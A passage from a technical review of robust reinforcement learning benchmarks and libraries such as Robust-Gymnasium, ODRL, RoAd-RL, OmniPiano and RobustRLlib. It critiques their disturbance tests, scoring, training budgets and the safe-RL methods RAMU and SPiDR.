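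In the last experiment, the program sends a language model the current state, the current and previous rewards, and a permitted noise range. It prompts the model to revise the state slightly if the reward has risen, and the agent receives the revised version. With noise limited to 0.2–0.8, these attacks lowered PPO's return more than uniform noise from the same range, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500.

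The language model is a weak substitute for a trained adversary. It receives no description of the policy, and it is prompted to produce noise that will improve the learning algorithm's robustness, not to find the most harmful state. The printed example also passes the model's reply to the agent without checking that the change is within the limit. Some of the language model's advantage over uniform noise could therefore come from larger changes rather than better-chosen ones.

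In further tests, two multi-agent algorithms, MAPPO and IPPO, earned lower returns when noise affected all the agents. MAPPO's return fell less when the noise affected only some of them. Of two safe RL algorithms, PCRPO withstood noise in actions and safety costs better than CRPO, and performed better with the noise than without it.

### Return in deployment and return in the worst case

Gu and colleagues mainly score a policy by its return in what they call the original, or deployment, environment. They mention worst-case return and CVaR as alternatives. When the noise is random, their score averages over the noise at one chosen level rather than taking the minimum over an uncertainty set.

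The difference can change which policy looks better. In the friction example from the first section, policy A looks better if both policies are tested only on the normal floor. Deployment return is a sensible score if the engineer knows where the robot will work. If the engineer knows only a range of conditions, the return under one of them is weak evidence of the return under the others.

A user could still calculate a worst-case score with Robust-Gymnasium, but would first have to choose the set of disturbances.

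### Breadth and comparability

A broad suite can reveal failures that a narrow one misses. For example, a method developed only on altered masses could fail when a sensor is slightly noisy, and RRLS would not reveal this. Shared code makes such checks easier and lets researchers test combinations of disturbances, such as the weak motors and inaccurate sensors that a worn robot may have at the same time.

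Robust-Gymnasium's flexibility makes results harder to compare. If a researcher can leave each of the state, reward, action and environment undisturbed or disturb it at one of three levels, a single task has 255 disturbed versions, even before the researcher chooses the type or timing of the noise. Two papers could both report results on "Robust-Gymnasium Hopper" without sharing any tests. A researcher could also try many versions and report only those on which a new method does well.

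Gu and colleagues suggest moving from random to adversarial disturbances and from simple robots to complex ones. This orders the tests by difficulty but doesn't fix the noise levels. Making a short list of tests compulsory and leaving the rest of the suite for exploration would make some scores comparable while keeping most of the breadth.

### Other recent suites

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests adaptation to new dynamics. An agent has plenty of data from a source environment and a little from a target environment with different dynamics, and it is scored only on its performance in the target. Friction and gravity, for example, can be 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times their source values. Other tasks restrict joints, resize limbs or change the layout of a maze. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

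In ODRL's main experiments, agents had a million steps in the source environment and 100,000 in the target. No algorithm was best across all the changes between environments, and training SAC on data from both often worked well. A policy's return in the source environment did not reliably predict its return in the target. Because the agents learn from target data, a high ODRL score does not show that a policy would perform well there without that data.

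In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) test defences that are added after training and process the observations without changing the policy. They attack agents in a moon-lander task and a motorway-driving task at five fixed strengths, including zero. The table gives the average return across these strengths as a fraction of the return without attacks or defences. DQN is a standard algorithm for discrete actions. FGSM and PGD both use the policy's gradients to change the observation, FGSM in one step and PGD in ten smaller ones.

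| Agent and attack | No defence | Averaging recent observations | Rounding observations | Replacing suspicious observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −2.02 |
| Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Motorway, SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Averaging the last three observations helped the lander but nearly halved the motorway agent's return, even though the attack alone had not reduced it. Replacing suspicious observations did more harm than the attack in all three cases. These results may overstate how well even the successful defences work, because the attacks are computed from the policy's gradients and ignore the defence. An adversary trained against the policy and defence together, as ATLA's method allows, would be a harder test.

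*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies Robust-Gymnasium's framework to simulated robot hands playing the piano. Gu also worked on OmniPiano. Of its 912 task settings, 216 test robustness. Each disturbance has fixed low, medium and high levels, which make it easier for different research groups to run the same test. For Gaussian observation noise, the standard deviations are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. In experiments with PPO, disturbed actions and shifted starting positions of the hands reduced performance most.

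OmniPiano also measures how accurately the hands play, using an F1 score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of pressed keys that are correct with the share of required keys that are pressed. In one multi-agent test, the lowest level of observation noise reduced F1 from about 0.29 to 0.15 but barely changed the reward. Judged by reward alone, this policy would have seemed robust.

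## RobustRLlib: robust algorithms compared on one set of tests

Robust-Gymnasium lets each research group choose the disturbances, but for RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues fixed them in advance and tested many algorithms under them. The library contains 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones with a common programming interface. Two of its designers, Laixi Shi and Shangding Gu, also worked on Robust-Gymnasium, and Shi helped develop two of the tested methods, RSC and SPiDR.

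The table groups the robust algorithms by the kind of change they target. A semantic change alters how a scene looks, such as an object's colour, or what the task refers to, such as the position of a goal.

| Stated target | Learns by running a simulator (online) | Learns from a fixed dataset (offline) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | RARL (two versions), DR (two versions), RAMU, SPiDR | RFQI, RAMBO, ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL |
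| Observations | ATLA, ATLA-SA | RORL, ATLA-IQL |
| Semantics | RSC | RSC-IQL |

ATLA-SA adds to ATLA a memory of the last 100 steps and a penalty for acting very differently on similar readings. RORL uses a similar penalty offline. RAMBO and ROMB learn a model of the dynamics, then push it towards outcomes that are bad for the policy but still fit the data. FWM and PLR-PVL generate several future steps at a time and train the critic on them. Many of the offline methods build on implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard algorithm that never uses the critic to evaluate actions missing from the data.

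RobustRLlib does not include M2TD3, IWOCS or NR-MDP, so its results cannot show whether M2TD3 is more robust than DR. The RRLS experiment left this uncertain on four of its five tasks.

### How a test is specified

Each test has a source (the part of the system that changes), a factor (the quantity that changes), a mode (how the program chooses the change), a size, a rule for when to redraw the change, an optional schedule and a random seed. Another research group can repeat the test exactly from these settings. The source can be observations, actions, dynamics, rewards, semantics or latency (a delay in sensing or acting). In one Hopper test, the source is the dynamics and the factor is motor strength, which falls steadily to 80% of normal over 1,000 steps.

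The main comparison uses 220 tests, split evenly between online and offline methods. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, the program changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10, 20, 30 or 40% in either direction, at levels Q1 to Q4 respectively. The other tasks include reaching with a Fetch arm, opening a door with a robot hand, moving through a maze, driving a racing car and landing a spacecraft. The severity of a level varies by task. At Q1, Hopper's motors lose or gain 10% of their strength, but the Fetch arm's motors lose 60%.

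Of the 220 tests, 212 change the dynamics and the other eight interfere with actions in the mazes. No test disturbs observations, although four of the robust methods compared target such disturbances. Each test changes only one factor, so none combines a heavy robot with weak motors.

### How the results become one score

Chen and colleagues convert a policy's mean return $\bar R$ on a task into

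$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}.$$

For Hopper, the two reference returns are −20.27, from a random policy, and 3,234.3, from an expert, so a return of 1,607 scores 50. The references are the same for every method, which avoids the weakness of the RRLS score, whose unit changes with M2TD3's measured gain. A score of 100 still means different things on different tasks, since it is an expert's return on Hopper but only IQL's normal return on the moon lander.

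The researchers average the tests within each factor, then the factors within each task, then the tasks, with equal weight. One test on the Fetch arm therefore counts three times as much as one on Hopper, which has more factors and more tests per factor.

An average over tasks can hide large differences between them. Methods that reuse old data, such as SAC, generally did better on the walking robots, while methods that learn only from recent episodes, such as PPO, did better on the online maze and the racing car. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) also advises against aggregate results, because the ranking of algorithms depends on their settings in ways that vary between environments.

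Chen and colleagues define robust RL by worst-case return but report no worst-case score, so the averages could hide a complete failure in one test. The Q4 results cover only the largest changes, but they are also averages and combine opposite changes, such as very weak and very strong gravity. The appendix shows results for each task only as charts.

### How large the robust methods' lead is

The main comparison covers 20 algorithms, 14 robust and 6 standard. The researchers trained each with five seeds and ran every finished policy for 20 episodes per test. On average, the robust methods scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at Q1 and 5.1 points more at Q4. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.

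Part of this lead comes from the choice of base algorithm. The next table compares each group of methods with all six standard algorithms, and then with the algorithms its own members build on. Brackets give 95% intervals, and the last column counts the methods that have a matching base algorithm in the experiment.

| Group | Lead over all standard algorithms | Lead over own base algorithm | Methods with a match |
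|---|---|---|---|
| Online, altered simulator (RARL, DR) | 9.6 | 6.6 [3.8, 9.6] | 2 |
| Online, normal simulator (ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC) | 9.5 | 5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | 3 |
| Offline, changed learning rule (RFQI, RORL, ATLA-IQL) | 2.9 | 3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | 1 |
| Offline, changed data (RSC-IQL, RAMBO) | 7.6 | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | 1 |
| Offline, generated futures (ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL) | 9.8 | 2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | 3 |

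The last group has the largest lead over the standard algorithms, but its lead over IQL, on which all three methods build, is only about a quarter as large. Comparing a robust technique with its own base algorithm is the better way to judge it. The gains measured this way are about 6 points online and at most 4 offline. Chen and colleagues suggest that offline gains are smaller because a fixed dataset covers few of the altered conditions and because offline algorithms are already cautious.

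The robust group also has a larger share of algorithms that learn online (six of 14) than the standard group (two of six). If online policies scored 20 points higher than offline ones for reasons unrelated to robustness, this alone would give the robust group a lead of about 2 points.

### Whether the methods had an equal chance

Chen and colleagues ran the same tests on every method but kept each method's own training procedure, and the amount of training differs between methods.

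| Method | Training | Matching standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| DR with SAC, RSC | 1 million steps | SAC, 1 million |
| RARL with PPO | 2 million steps | PPO, 2 million |
| ATLA, ATLA-SA | About 5 million steps | PPO, 2 million |
| ATLA-IQL, RSC-IQL, ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL | 1 million updates | IQL, 1 million |
| RAMBO | 2 million updates on MuJoCo and the door | None |
| RORL | 3 million updates on MuJoCo and the door | None |
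| RFQI | 500,000 updates, with larger batches | None |

The researchers name ATLA-SA as the strongest online method and RORL as the strongest offline one. Both had the most training steps or updates in their track, which may explain some of their success. The difference in training length between ATLA and PPO matches the one in ATLA's original experiments, which makes the new results comparable with the old ones but does not separate the effect of the method from that of longer training. The 5 million steps also include only the policy's training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that this kind of alternating training takes twice as many steps, because the adversary has to learn too.

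Training every algorithm for the same number of steps would not necessarily be fairer. On Walker, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours, half as long as 1 million steps of SAC. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats tuning as part of a method and defines a fair comparison as one that gives every algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well. RobustRLlib's appendix lists the final settings but not how many alternatives the researchers tried for each method. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) describes full tuning runs for five offline methods on each of 114 datasets, which shows how much computation equal tuning can require.

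Some settings affect what the results mean. On Walker, the weight of RAMBO's adversary is zero, so RAMBO's score there does not measure adversarial training. RFQI keeps the best policy from its training run, while the other methods keep the last.

The methods also train in different environments. On the walking robots, SAC trains only in the nominal environment, while DR trains with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying by up to 10%. The main comparison then tests these same three factors, and the Q1 tests lie exactly at the edge of DR's training range. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* recommends keeping training and test environments separate where possible.

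In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) measured how much it can help to know which physical parameter will change. They trained simulated robots to respect a safety limit, then altered one parameter. Policies trained with domain randomisation on that parameter met the limit in 76% of cases. When randomisation had varied a different parameter, the figure was 55%, barely above the 51% for training without randomisation.

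The clearest comparisons in RobustRLlib are between methods with the same base algorithm, budget and access, such as FWM and IQL. DR and SAC share an algorithm and a budget, so the difference in their results shows how much training on the right factors helps, though an engineer may not know those factors in advance.

### Which method withstands which change

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested each source separately, using the same 22 settings on Hopper for online and offline methods. The settings included random sensor errors, a fixed error in every motor command, a 60-newton push every 250 steps and an action delay of one control step (8 milliseconds). They changed rewards only during training. They used a separate door task to test online methods under semantic changes.

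DR with SAC did best under changes in dynamics and delayed actions, and ATLA-SA with PPO did best under disturbed observations and actions. The leading offline method varied from source to source. The researchers conclude that a method's stated target does not reliably predict its strengths.

The online leaders are weak evidence for this conclusion. DR and ATLA-SA each led on the uncertainty they target, which is dynamics for DR and observations for ATLA-SA. Their other two wins were on actions and latency, which no method in the library targets. The main comparison is better evidence. Almost all of its tests change the dynamics, yet the three online methods designed for observations or semantics led the standard algorithms by 9.5 points, nearly the same as the 9.6 for RARL and DR. ATLA's longer training may have helped here too, though.

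### Several changes at once

The researchers then tested only ATLA-SA and RORL under several changes at once. On Hopper, they varied friction, masses and motor strength, pushed the torso, added noise to the torques and delayed each action by one or two steps. On Pusher, in which an arm pushes an object to a goal, they changed the physics, the sensors and the timing, and moved the goal by 25 cm.

Both methods fell below half of their normal score on both tasks. Changes in dynamics lowered scores the most. The second most harmful change was latency on Hopper, which lowered the score by about two-thirds, and the displaced goal on Pusher, which lowered it by about a quarter. A late command can make a hopping robot fall, while an arm that acts late may only move less accurately. The experiment did not include DR with SAC, although that combination had done best on Hopper under changes in dynamics.

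The Pusher test is also extremely severe. It multiplies the mass of each arm segment by 0.03 to 32 and joint damping by 0.02 to 1,800. Chen and colleagues attribute these ranges to Peng and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, but each limit is the original raised to the power of 2.5, so the ranges appear to be deliberately harsher.

### Robust methods with a safety limit

RAMU and SPiDR address a problem in which the policy must also meet a safety limit. Each step has a reward and a cost, such as a cost for moving a joint close to the end of its range, and the expected total cost must not exceed a budget $d$. A policy that stays within the budget in the nominal environment may exceed it in an altered one.

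Queeney and Benosman developed RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty) for cases in which only one training environment is available. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, the program invents several alternative outcomes,

$$\tilde s=s+(s'-s)(1+x),$$

where it draws $x$ at random for each component of the state. In their experiments, $x$ lay between −0.2 and 0.2, so a forward movement of 10 cm could become anything from 8 to 12 cm. The program calculates the critic's target for five such outcomes, sorts them and gives the worst ones more weight. With the published settings, the worst of the five receives about 46% of the weight and the best about 6%. It does this separately for reward and cost.

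Queeney and Benosman prove that this weighting is equivalent to a worst case over probability distributions on the possible dynamics, with the distribution chosen independently at each state and action. This is milder than assuming the single worst dynamics. In their tests, RAMU met the safety limit in 80% of cases, about as often as a method trained against an adversary (82%), and it avoided the adversary's risky interventions during training. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) reports 87% for a stricter worst-case method, with slightly lower reward.

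As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, start from domain randomisation instead. At each step, the program also tries the policy's action in $n$ other simulators with random parameters and measures how much their predictions differ. It then trains the policy with the increased cost

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s'_j),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(s'_j)$ is the variance of the predictions for component $j$ of the next state, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The policy learns to avoid situations in which small errors in the physics could have large effects.

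If the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's errors, the policy also stays within the budget on the real robot. An engineer cannot confirm that the penalty is large enough from simulation alone, because simulators that all omit the same effect can produce similar results and still be wrong. The evidence from real robots is encouraging but limited to five trials with a model race car and ten with a four-legged robot. SPiDR stayed within its budget on both, while DR exceeded it despite having met it in simulation. On the four-legged robot, SPiDR completed every trial without falling and RAMU completed 12%. Better tuning might have improved RAMU's result, since As and colleagues ran it with its default settings.

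### The humanoid and the drawer

Chen and colleagues compared both safe methods with PPO, DR and ATLA in Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel. All five methods used PPO, with three seeds and 128 episodes per test. Each method got the same amount of training, about 147 million steps on the first task and 157 million on the second, and ATLA's total included its adversary's training. Steps in SPiDR's extra simulators, eight for each main one, do not seem to count towards the limit.

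The first task was walking with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The score was the return under conditions beyond the training range, and the safety measure was the share of episodes in which the robot stayed upright for 20 seconds despite action delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest scores kept the robot upright in only about a quarter of these episodes. It is unclear how much the training included delays. The general list of training ranges includes them, but the DR settings for this task list only sensor noise and pushes.

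In the second task, a Franka robot arm had to open a drawer by more than 30 cm. DR succeeded in 99.6% of episodes but never stayed within the cost budget for joint limits. SPiDR had the same success rate and stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes. A high task score is therefore weak evidence of safety. The comparison overstates the advantage of SPiDR's particular method, because DR had no cost limit during training, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that any safe method should be expected to beat an unconstrained one on safety. A better test would include DR with an ordinary cost limit, as the SPiDR experiments did.

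### A policy that works from camera images

The final test used π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues trained it further on demonstrations of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then varied eight factors.

The model kept 95% of its normal score at the largest change in gravity, but only 33% at the strongest blur. Altering the brightness changed the images about seven times as much as the blur did but hardly affected the score, so the size of an image change was a poor guide to its effect on the score. To check that the tests were realistic, the researchers used measurements from the physical robot, which had a delay of 83 milliseconds and command errors of about 0.02 radians. Both values fall at the second of the four levels.

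The score measures how closely the joints follow a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery goes in. A small error during insertion could ruin the task but barely lower the score, while a successful movement that differs from the demonstration could score much lower. The experiment also tested only one model and included no robust training method for comparison.
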